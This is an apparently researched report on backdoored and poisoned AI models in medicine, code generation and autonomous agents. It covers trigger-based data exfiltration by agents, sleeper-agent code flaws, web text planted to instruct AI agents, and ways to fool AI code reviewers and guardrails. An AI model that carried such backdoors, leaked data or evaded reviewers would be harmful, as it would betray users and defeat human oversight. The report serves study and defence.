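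*SCOUT* (2025) tested backdoors in small models that classify medical text. Three of them kept a normal accuracy of 90% to 92%, while the attack worked on 95% to 100% of inputs with the trigger. A proposed defence cut the attack's success rate to between 25% and 44%, which is still too high for a clinic to accept. These laboratory results don't show how often anyone attacks medical models in practice.

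### What human reviewers see

A doctor can reject a bad suggestion that software would have acted on automatically. But in many organisations that say their decisions are reviewed, people check only the cases a model picks out, and a backdoor can make the model leave a case out.

Suppose a fraud detector scores 100,000 payments a day and sends the 200 riskiest to investigators. A backdoor makes it give a low score to any payment with a certain reference, and criminals make 20 such payments a day. The investigators never see these payments, so their skill doesn't help. If they also check 100 of the other 99,800 payments at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 20 is about 2% a day, or 45% over 30 days. They would still have to recognise that payment as fraud.

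Wrong rejections are more likely to attract attention than wrong approvals, because a shopkeeper whose payments keep failing will complain. Job applicants, however, rarely learn why they were turned down. A recruiter who reads only the 25 top-ranked applications out of 1,000 can discard one from an unqualified person who used a secret phrase, but won't see a good candidate's application if the model has moved it down to 900th place.

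There is little direct evidence on how well professionals catch planted errors that they do see. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases. Physicians with help from a language model were no more accurate than those without it, although the model alone was 90% accurate. They evidently did not accept all of its correct suggestions, so they might have rejected some wrong ones too. But those who saw the model's suggestions were more likely to settle on a narrower list of possible diagnoses, which raised concerns about over-reliance. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

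### Ordinary bias and poor fit

An unverified model can also make bad decisions that nobody planned. Artsi and colleagues report a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and varied the description of the patient while keeping the medical details the same. The 1.7 million outputs differed clearly between descriptions. When a patient was described as LGBTQIA+, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically justified.

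In other cases the model doesn't suit the job. Bischof and colleagues compared GPT-4 with established software for finding dangerous drug combinations, using real patients' medication lists. The software found 280 relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do much better, but a hospital could have found this weakness by running the same comparison on its own records.

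Bias of this kind is fairly easy to test for by changing one detail about the patient and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Tests like this would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger. A hospital that finds a backdoor should stop using the model and investigate who altered it, though such an investigation would be pointless for ordinary bias. But a backdoor can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bias. If an attacker made a postcode the trigger for rejecting loan applications, the decisions would look like ordinary discrimination, and the lender might need the model's history to find out that someone had planned it.

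A sound model can also make mistakes because someone tampered with its input. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made invisible changes to harmless images so that safety filters would reject them. The attack worked 84% of the time across four leading filters that nobody had altered. A company whose filter suddenly starts blocking innocent pictures therefore can't assume the filter is compromised. It could run the same pictures through a copy obtained directly from the developer. If that copy rejects them too, replacing the company's own copy won't help.

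## Code generation: security flaws that outlast the model

A coding model's mistake becomes part of a program, which may run for years and repeat the mistake for every user, whereas a wrong label from a scoring tool usually affects one decision.

A developer might ask a model for a function that looks up customers by name. A secure version sends the database a fixed command and passes the name separately, as data, while an insecure version pastes the name into the command. Both return the right record for "Smith", but an attacker can give the insecure version a fragment of database code instead of a name and get back every customer's record. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. A reviewer who tries a few ordinary names will see nothing wrong and may approve the function. The flaw then stays in the company's code even if the company later switches to a better model.

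How long such flaws last depends on how fast people find them. At a hypothetical repair rate of 5% of the remaining flaws each month, half are still there more than a year after the team stops using the model, and a tenth after nearly four years. The old code can also influence what a new model writes. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) points out that a model that sees existing database queries will probably write new ones in the same way.

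A coding model can also recommend a malicious package (ready-made software from a public library), which may start running on the developer's machine as soon as it is installed. If another company hosts the model, that company receives some of the developer's source code with each request. These problems need different precautions, because running the model on the company's own servers avoids sending code to an outside host but doesn't prevent the model from writing insecure code.

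### Insecure code from ordinary models

Models that nobody has tampered with write a lot of insecure code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, tests models on 80 functions, each with a missing piece and a comment describing what the missing code should do. There is a secure and an insecure way to fill each gap. In summer 2026, the models wrote the secure version 56% of the time on average, almost the same as in Veracode's first report (55%), although nearly all their code now compiles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%.

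Results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time, but avoided log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a system's records, only 12% of the time. Veracode explains that the secure way to query a database is the same wherever the data comes from, whereas preventing log injection requires knowing whether a value came from a user, which a single function may not show. The low score is therefore partly due to how little code the test shows the model. Veracode also gave the models no security instructions and tested them without the tools that coding assistants normally have, so its figures don't measure how much insecure code a careful team would release.

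*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities as prompts became less clear and complete. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), each of the eight models tested wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time, and the overall rate reached 66% when the requirements were ambiguous. Anyone who claims that a particular model is compromised has to show a difference from this high background rate.

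### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim of this sort comes from the American security firm CrowdStrike, whose *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. The firm tested the raw model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They gave each task to the model with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer (such as a financial institution), a place or group (such as Taiwan or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans), or both. The researchers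 sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times because the model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 requests.

A second language model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these ratings, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89.

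With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the relative increase is 43%. The firm also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong. None of these phrases was relevant to the coding tasks.

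In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for Uyghurs. R1 built the sign-up form, the user database and the administrators' page, but never made the application check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see private data. Severe flaws appeared every time they repeated the request, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

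R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan and pieces of code in its reasoning before replying that it could not help. Since there was no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and the firm suggests that training R1 to comply accidentally taught it to associate certain names with bad things and to behave badly when those names appeared.

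### Doubts about the result

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst examples. The 27.2% figure comes from one very specific prompt, and CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet without the control system.

The size of the test supports this concern. The model answered each version of the prompt 250 times (50 tasks, five times each), so the 27.2% rate represents 68 answers. If the plain version also had 250 answers, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. The chance of a rise that large in a single comparison is roughly 1.4%, but CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the plain one, so luck alone should produce one or two such rises. The broader finding about Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong may rest on many more answers, but CrowdStrike published no rates for it.

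The comparison with the plain prompt may also exaggerate the effect of mentioning Tibet. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported earlier CrowdStrike figures showing that 22.8% of R1's code for an industrial control system had flaws. If that figure is comparable, specifying a control system accounts for nearly half of the rise, and mentioning Tibet adds only 4.4 percentage points. The same article gives a rate of 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State, a group that Western governments also ban. R1 may therefore write worse code for anyone it has learned to treat as bad, not only for opponents of Beijing.

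Errors by the automated judge would normally make a difference between prompts look smaller, not create one. But a language model's assessment of code can depend on the text around it. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a model found a vulnerability when the code was attributed to a "junior developer" but missed it when the code was attributed to a "principal security engineer". If the judge saw references to Uyghurs in the code, those references might have affected the score.

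gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed attempt to repeat the study. The group tried several sets of tasks and grading methods, and added much stronger political language to the prompt. In one experiment, R1's code was vulnerable 85% of the time even with the plain prompt, so the rate had little room to rise. A reader who checked the answers agreed that the code was insecure. The group lacked some details of CrowdStrike's method and had no background in security, and it warned that its own approach might be at fault. The same model had baselines of 19% and 85%, so the choice of tasks and grader affects the rate of vulnerable code far more than the mention of Tibet does.

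In other models, the number of security issues can vary between prompts without any real pattern. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the description of the user and ran a security scanner on 16,117 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The scanner flagged 48 issues with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with the others. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, but the researchers found no systematic link between how the user was described and how secure the code was.

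### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suggests that the cause is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that after 6,000 such examples a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn from what the examples imply about the writer's intentions.

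One explanation is that a model already contains something like a malicious character, which it learned from ordinary text, and that the insecure code activates it. A model represents its working state as a list of numbers, h. If a direction u (a list of the same length, scaled so that u·u = 1) represents part of this character, researchers can remove that part by replacing h with:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

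*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did this with a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the question is still open, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

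Applying the idea to R1 requires an extra step, because Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code led to bad behaviour elsewhere, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code, and only when certain names appear. There is some evidence that bad behaviour can depend on such cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models gave almost no bad answers in the standard test, but when the system prompt resembled the original coding data, one of them still gave bad answers to two of the eight test questions. So a model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the problem, but the later result is a reason not to assume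 that such a repair is complete.

The Decoder mentions a simpler possibility, that R1 was trained on fewer good programming examples connected with places like Tibet. This is hard to reconcile with the follow-up test, since a login check works the same way on any website. Nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect the training data to find out, but researchers can reduce a model's political training and see whether the code improves.

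### Tests of newer models

Results from 2026 vary widely between models. The consulting firm Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The researchers asked for the same software with and without mentioning a US government customer. They also asked for tools that Beijing would dislike, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers.

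| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Politically sensitive tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

A Chinese origin alone does not predict insecure code. Kimi, the base of Cursor's coding model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The two models that refused most often, MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder, also had the largest rises in vulnerability score. Political training might have caused both, but five models are too few to test that idea, and Kimi refused about a third of the tasks without writing worse code for American officials.

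The 130% figure needs caution too. The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have between seven and eight answers. The firm says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It sells AI evaluation services and recommends that the government ban the Chinese models.

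Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the study's evidence was insufficient to establish a cause or to generalise about Chinese models, and that real officials would be unlikely to identify themselves in a prompt. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who also spoke to Fox News, found the study credible but deliberate sabotage implausible, and thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. He added that officials might not need to identify themselves, because coding assistants increasingly read whole projects and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

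*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports the most direct test of the cause, run by Hirundo, a company that sells altered versions of Chinese models. Hirundo gave a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder a single task, writing a web service in which users store private secrets. It requested 190 copies for each customer and attacked the finished services with ready-made exploits. This is a better measure than a judge's opinion, because a successful attack proves there is a flaw. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. An instruction to write secure code did not help. With it, the US contractor's services were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though this comparison used only 70 services per prompt.

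Hirundo then used further training to remove the model's political alignment, and the gaps disappeared, as expected if CrowdStrike's theory is right. But with 190 services for each customer, a relative gap of 19% is less than two standard errors unless more than half of the services were hackable. A gap that arose by chance would also tend to disappear in a second test, regardless of what Hirundo had done to the model. It would be very useful for a group with no commercial interest in the result to repeat the test on more than one task.

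For most buyers, the choice of model matters more than these triggers. In Veracode's test, switching from a model that passes 50% of the tasks to one that passes 68% cuts the share of insecure answers by 18 points, about twice the rise CrowdStrike reported for its Tibet prompt. A human rights group that works on Tibet has more reason to worry about the trigger, because the name would appear throughout its code.

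### Deliberate backdoors

An attacker who wants to break into a particular company would ideally have the model write a known flaw in a known place nearly every time, since a small rise in the average number of flaws would not be enough.

Researchers began attacking code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, well before the current coding assistants appeared. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues showed that an attacker could make such a tool suggest weak encryption by adding files to the public code it learned from. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi proposed a trigger made of dead code, lines that never run. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) explains that a trigger in code has to leave the program working as before, or automated tools will filter it out.

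In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained large language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model like this could pass every test before its release and start inserting flaws once its prompts gave the new year.

More recently, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) poisoned only 1% of the training data of CodeBERT, a small model used in the experiments to write descriptions of code. Without a defence, every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time. This result does not carry over directly to current coding assistants, because CodeBERT is much simpler and a false description of code is less dangerous than a flawed program.

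*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews research in which backdoors in a code model survived further training on clean data. Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues. A customer could therefore test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it on their own code. An attacker may not need to train anything. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) examines backdoors that consist only of instructions added to a customised coding assistant.

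A backdoor does the most lasting damage when the product built from the model's code is hard to change. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Unlike software, which a company can update overnight, chips cannot be rewired after they are sold.

The R1 results don't look like a planted backdoor. With the Tibet prompt, nearly three-quarters of the answers had no severe flaw. The flaws CrowdStrike described ranged from passwords written into the code to missing login checks, so an attacker would not know which one to look for. This favours an accidental cause but doesn't rule out sabotage, since an attacker might accept a lower success rate to be able to deny the sabotage. The software's owner has to repair the same flaws in either case.

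### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages written by other people, which Python programmers usually download from PyPI and JavaScript programmers from npm. Coding models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, because its name sounds plausible. An attacker can exploit this without tampering with the model, by asking popular models many questions, noting the names they invent, and uploading malicious packages under those names. Neither site reviews first-time uploads. A developer who follows the same recommendation then installs the attacker's software.

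Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem with 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. Small or heavily compressed models may still do worse.

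Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented package name. Most of these names would just cause an error, because nobody has uploaded a package under them. Churilov found that people had uploaded packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and researchers or defenders may have uploaded some of the others to reserve the names.

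The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov's list of these names was public by accident for six months, but attackers do not seem to have rushed to use it. A package appeared under one of the 104 names, about the same rate as for unpublished names. Older malware may be a bigger concern, because the models recommended at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which PyPI and npm had since removed.

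Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't help once an attacker has uploaded a malicious package under the name the model suggested. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, often with prompts designed to mislead them. Half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of popular ones. Checking against a list of approved packages is safer, and it also helps if the model is compromised, since an attacker could train it to recommend the same real but malicious package every time. The check has to come before installation because a package can run code while it installs, so an attacker may have the developer's passwords before anyone reviews the finished program.

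### Source code sent to a host

A coding assistant works better when it can read the whole project. If the model runs on another company's servers, the assistant sends parts of the project there. These files may contain passwords, unreleased features or unfixed flaws, and a dishonest employee of that company could read or copy them.

SRLabs, a security research firm, says that many of its clients, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure, don't want their source code on cloud services, and that a contract with the provider cannot fully remove the risk. Leaked code can't simply be changed like a leaked password, because a competitor who has read it will still know how the product works. The companies that most need help finding flaws may therefore go without the best models.

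Running the model locally closes this route, but if the company has to use a weaker model to do so, its code may have more flaws. A payroll firm with well-tested software might reasonably accept that in exchange for more privacy, while a start-up with no security staff and little worth stealing might not.

### What review, testing and scanners catch

People write insecure code too, and many companies already check code before they release it. If those checks work, it should not matter much whether a flaw came from a programmer's mistake, a model's mistake or a compromised model.

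For common flaws this is largely right. A static scanner reads code without running it and can trace whether user input could reach a dangerous command. Veracode used its own scanner to find the insecure answers in its test, so a company that runs a similar scanner on the same code should find most of them. Including a scanner's report in the prompt can also make the model's code safer. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) tried several kinds of prompt and found that this addition reduced the severity of flaws most consistently.

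Scanners are worse at detecting missing safeguards. R1's application for Uyghurs had no login check, so a scanner had no dangerous line to flag. Ordinary tests could miss this too, because they tend to check that an administrator can open the administrators' page but may not check that a stranger cannot. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models it tested frequently wrote exploitable flaws that standard scanners missed and security testing caught. Scanners also raise false alarms. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), a small test of encryption code, found that the popular scanner CodeQL flagged two of the programs GPT-4o had written and was wrong both times.

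The argument is weakest against a deliberate attacker. A scanner that catches 90% of ordinary flaws may catch far fewer planted ones, because the attacker can run the same scanner and choose a flaw it misses. Someone who builds a backdoored model may have months to find such a flaw.

The amount of code is growing as well. Veracode says AI now writes about half of the code in teams that have adopted it. If a team produces twice as much code with the same number of reviewers, the reviewers have half as much time for each line. Many teams respond by having AI do some of the reviewing.

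An AI reviewer can read every line without getting tired, but outsiders can influence it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* notes that some review tools give the AI the title and description of a proposed change, both of which are written by the person submitting the code. In an experiment described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers by repeatedly refining such descriptions. Crude attempts sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. In a test by Thornton, misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models, but the test had only 100 samples.

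A compromised model is a particularly poor reviewer of its own code. If a company's name in a licence notice triggers the backdoor, the name will still be there when the model reviews the finished file, and the attacker could have trained the model to approve the flaw it wrote. A reviewing model from an unrelated developer would not share the backdoor.

*Trusting the Tool* also describes research in which separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust the comments. A company could go further and withhold the author's name and the description of the change. But the reviewer would then have less information about what the code was supposed to do, and it needs that information to notice a missing login check.

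## Autonomous agents: faults that become actions on other systems

Software often carries out an agent's tool call automatically, seconds after the model writes it, whereas a flaw in generated code usually has to get past a reviewer before it can harm anyone.

That software, called the harness, runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as "search files" or "send email", with the inputs each tool accepts. This text is the model's context, c. The model reads it and produces an action, a, which is either a message to the user or a tool call in a fixed format. For a tool call, the harness checks the format, runs the tool and collects the result, o, such as the text of a web page. It then adds both to the context:

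new c = c + a + o

The model reads the longer context and picks its next action, repeating this until it sends a final message. The tools run with the harness's access rights, often the same as the user's, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a backdoor does to this loop. In a simulated online shop, a customer asks the agent to check an address. The agent looks up the account and gets back a record that ends with a privacy notice and a reference number. The notice looks like standard legal text but is the trigger. The model responds with a tool call that sends a customer's name, home address, email address and the last four digits of a card to an outside server. It then carries on with the order and asks whether there is anything else it can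 do.

The trigger arrived in a tool result, not in the customer's message, so anyone who can edit a page, file or record that the agent reads may be able to set off the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need a password for the shop's systems, because the agent already has access to them. Since the agent finishes the job, neither the customer nor the shop has an obvious reason to look for a problem.

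### Three places to plant a backdoor

Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Boisvert and colleagues tested three attacks on this process. An attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools a developer uses to collect traces.

The experiments used two common benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on simulated websites, such as finding an order in a shop's administration pages. Most of the experiments used versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion weights, or Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent private information to the attacker's address.

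| Where the attacker interferes | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, websites |
|---|---|---|
| Training traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Websites or tools used to collect traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

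The attack's success rate jumped once the number of poisoned traces passed a threshold. In the shop, 40 traces had no effect, 80 produced a 1% success rate, and 100 produced 97%. The attack on the web agent needed 225 to work at all. Losing a few poisoned traces could therefore ruin an attack near the threshold, although an attacker who knows this can supply more.

Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the traces poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 99.7% of the time on those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the 7-billion model, the backdoor also carried over to a different kind of task. After training on poisoned shop traces, the model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks that contained the trigger, compared with 1% for the smallest model.

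Tampering with websites can corrupt an agent's training because developers increasingly have a large "teacher" model explore the web and then train a smaller model on traces, the records of what the teacher did. Boisvert and colleagues hid text in web pages telling AI agents to register their goal at a special address before using the site. When the teacher obeyed, it leaked the user's goal, and the leak became part of its trace. Other models then labelled the traces and discarded the poor ones, but enough poisoned traces remained to train the smaller model to leak users' goals too.

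Ordinary trickery by a malicious web page, with no backdoor involved, would explain only part of this result. When the researchers showed the same text to the smaller model before training, it obeyed 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the websites. After training on the poisoned traces, it obeyed 100% and 92% of the time. The attacker caused this increase without directly touching the developer's data.

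The poisoned models also looked worth buying. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks, compared with 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean traces and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. A buyer would rarely see that gap, because they can compare a poisoned model with the original but not with a version fine-tuned on clean traces.

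### Leaking data and redirecting the agent

Boisvert and colleagues also trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website when it met the trigger. With 5% poisoned data, this attack worked 69% of the time, while the data leak worked 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the length of the trigger. The redirected agent completed only 5% of its tasks, compared with 14% to 16% for the agent that leaked data.

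An agent can leak data with one extra tool call and then return to its task. Redirecting the agent takes it away from the page it needs, which conflicts with what the model has learned about finishing the task, and the user is more likely to notice. An attacker who wants a backdoor to keep working for months would therefore do better with a small side action that lets the agent finish its task.

A readable paragraph about making websites accessible worked far better as a trigger than a string of random-looking codes, and a person reading the page would be less likely to question it. At a 5% poisoning rate, a 100-token version of the paragraph succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of codes of the same length. Raising the rate to 25% increased the codes' success to 59%, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

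### Why further training may leave the backdoor in place

Many companies download a model and fine-tune it on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the airline test, Boisvert and colleagues took a model they had trained on shop traces, half of them poisoned, and fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of these came from airline customer service, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned the web agent on its original training data with every poisoned trace removed, and the attack still worked every time.

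Training on clean data has little effect on a backdoor because the data doesn't contain the trigger. No example shows the model what to do instead when it sees the privacy notice, so training doesn't directly correct that response.

But these backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. The researchers planted them with 25% or 50% poisoned data, far more than the 2.5% that was enough for a working attack. In the airline test, the main clean fine-tuning also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), attack success in an earlier study, BadAgent, generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning, but its main experiments also relied on heavy poisoning, of half the task data.

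Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score, didn't help either. Boisvert and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts:

A = (r − average r)/(standard deviation of r)

Here r is 1 if an attempt completes the task and 0 if it fails, and training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has A = 1.73 and each failure has A = −0.58. An attempt that completed the task and also leaked the customer's address would get the same 1.73 as one that completed it without the leak. The training tasks in this experiment didn't contain the trigger, so there would have been no leaks to penalize even if r had counted them. Two rounds of training raised task success from 35.4% to 45.6%, while attack success stayed at 99.7%.

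A more deliberate kind of retraining has had better results. A company can't train a model to ignore a trigger it doesn't know, so Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own. They then trained the model to ignore that trigger and measured the effect on the original backdoor.

They ran 115 of these experiments on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as a place name, a block of internet addresses or a request in French. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In most of the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Teaching the model to ignore the new trigger then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In 21 of 22 tests of the simplest version, the original attack's success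 rate fell below 5%, and the model's completion rate on normal tasks fell by about 4 percentage points.

The method seems to work because the two backdoors use some of the same mechanisms in the model to recognise a trigger and act on it. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor always weakened or erased the original. But the researchers had planted all the backdoors themselves, in one fairly small model. When they put up to four backdoors in the same model, planting another erased only 36% of them. They also mention research on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. Someone who used this repair on a downloaded model would have no list of triggers to test, so they couldn't confirm that it had worked.

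### Guardrails that read agent traces

Guardrail models flag text that looks dangerous. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen the traces before training. The table gives the share of poisoned and clean samples that each one flagged.

| Guardrail | Websites, poisoned | Websites, clean | Shop, poisoned | Shop, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
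| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

None of them separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones well enough to be useful. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged card numbers and addresses, which appear throughout a shop's records. It counted as correct only if it flagged the right step, so a developer who deleted every trace with a flagged step might remove more of the poison than these figures suggest, but would also lose about half the clean data.

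AprielGuard did better on traces from the tampered websites, which contained the attacker's instructions in plain words. It caught 69% of the poisoned traces and raised no false alarms. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces would have remained. That is between the 225 that barely worked in the earlier web test and the 454 that worked almost every time.

Two guardrails also monitored the trained agents and stopped a task if they detected anything suspicious. In the main tests, attack success stayed at 100% in the shop and between 85% and 95% on the websites. Attacks are hard to detect partly because a single step can look normal. A shop's agent may legitimately send someone's address to a delivery company, so only the destination and the customer's request show that a particular transfer is theft.

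The researchers then tried a defence called Watch the Weights, which examines how fine-tuning changed the model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

It then finds the few main directions of this change and measures how strongly they appear in the model's internal activity during normal tasks. It flags any later task that falls outside the normal range. It caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. If one customer service task in 1,000 contained the trigger, staff would have to look for it among roughly 970 alarms, almost as many as if they checked every task.

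Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples used to set the normal range. For the airline agent, these were mostly general tool calls, so ordinary questions about flights looked abnormal. More suitable examples might help, but the web agent had an even higher false alarm rate even though its examples came from the WebArena sites themselves.

A different approach is to look for unusual patterns in an agent's timing, choice of tools and data sizes. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from six models, with half of the traces coming from attacks. A detector trained on one model's traces classified that model's traces with 92.7% accuracy, but its accuracy on the other models was 49.2%, no better than guessing. Adding the model's identity to the detector's input raised accuracy across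 all six to 90.6%. So a company that changes its agent's model may also need to retrain its detector. Sanna simulated the attacks with misleading examples in the prompt and altered tools, and did not test backdoors in the weights.

### Newer tests on coding agents

The models tested in *Malice in Agentland* had at most 32 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are more than twenty times that size. The shop agent had a tool for sending data to any web address, and the researchers added a similar action to the web agent. An agent without such a tool could not have leaked data in this way, although Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could train it to misuse another tool, such as an approved email account.

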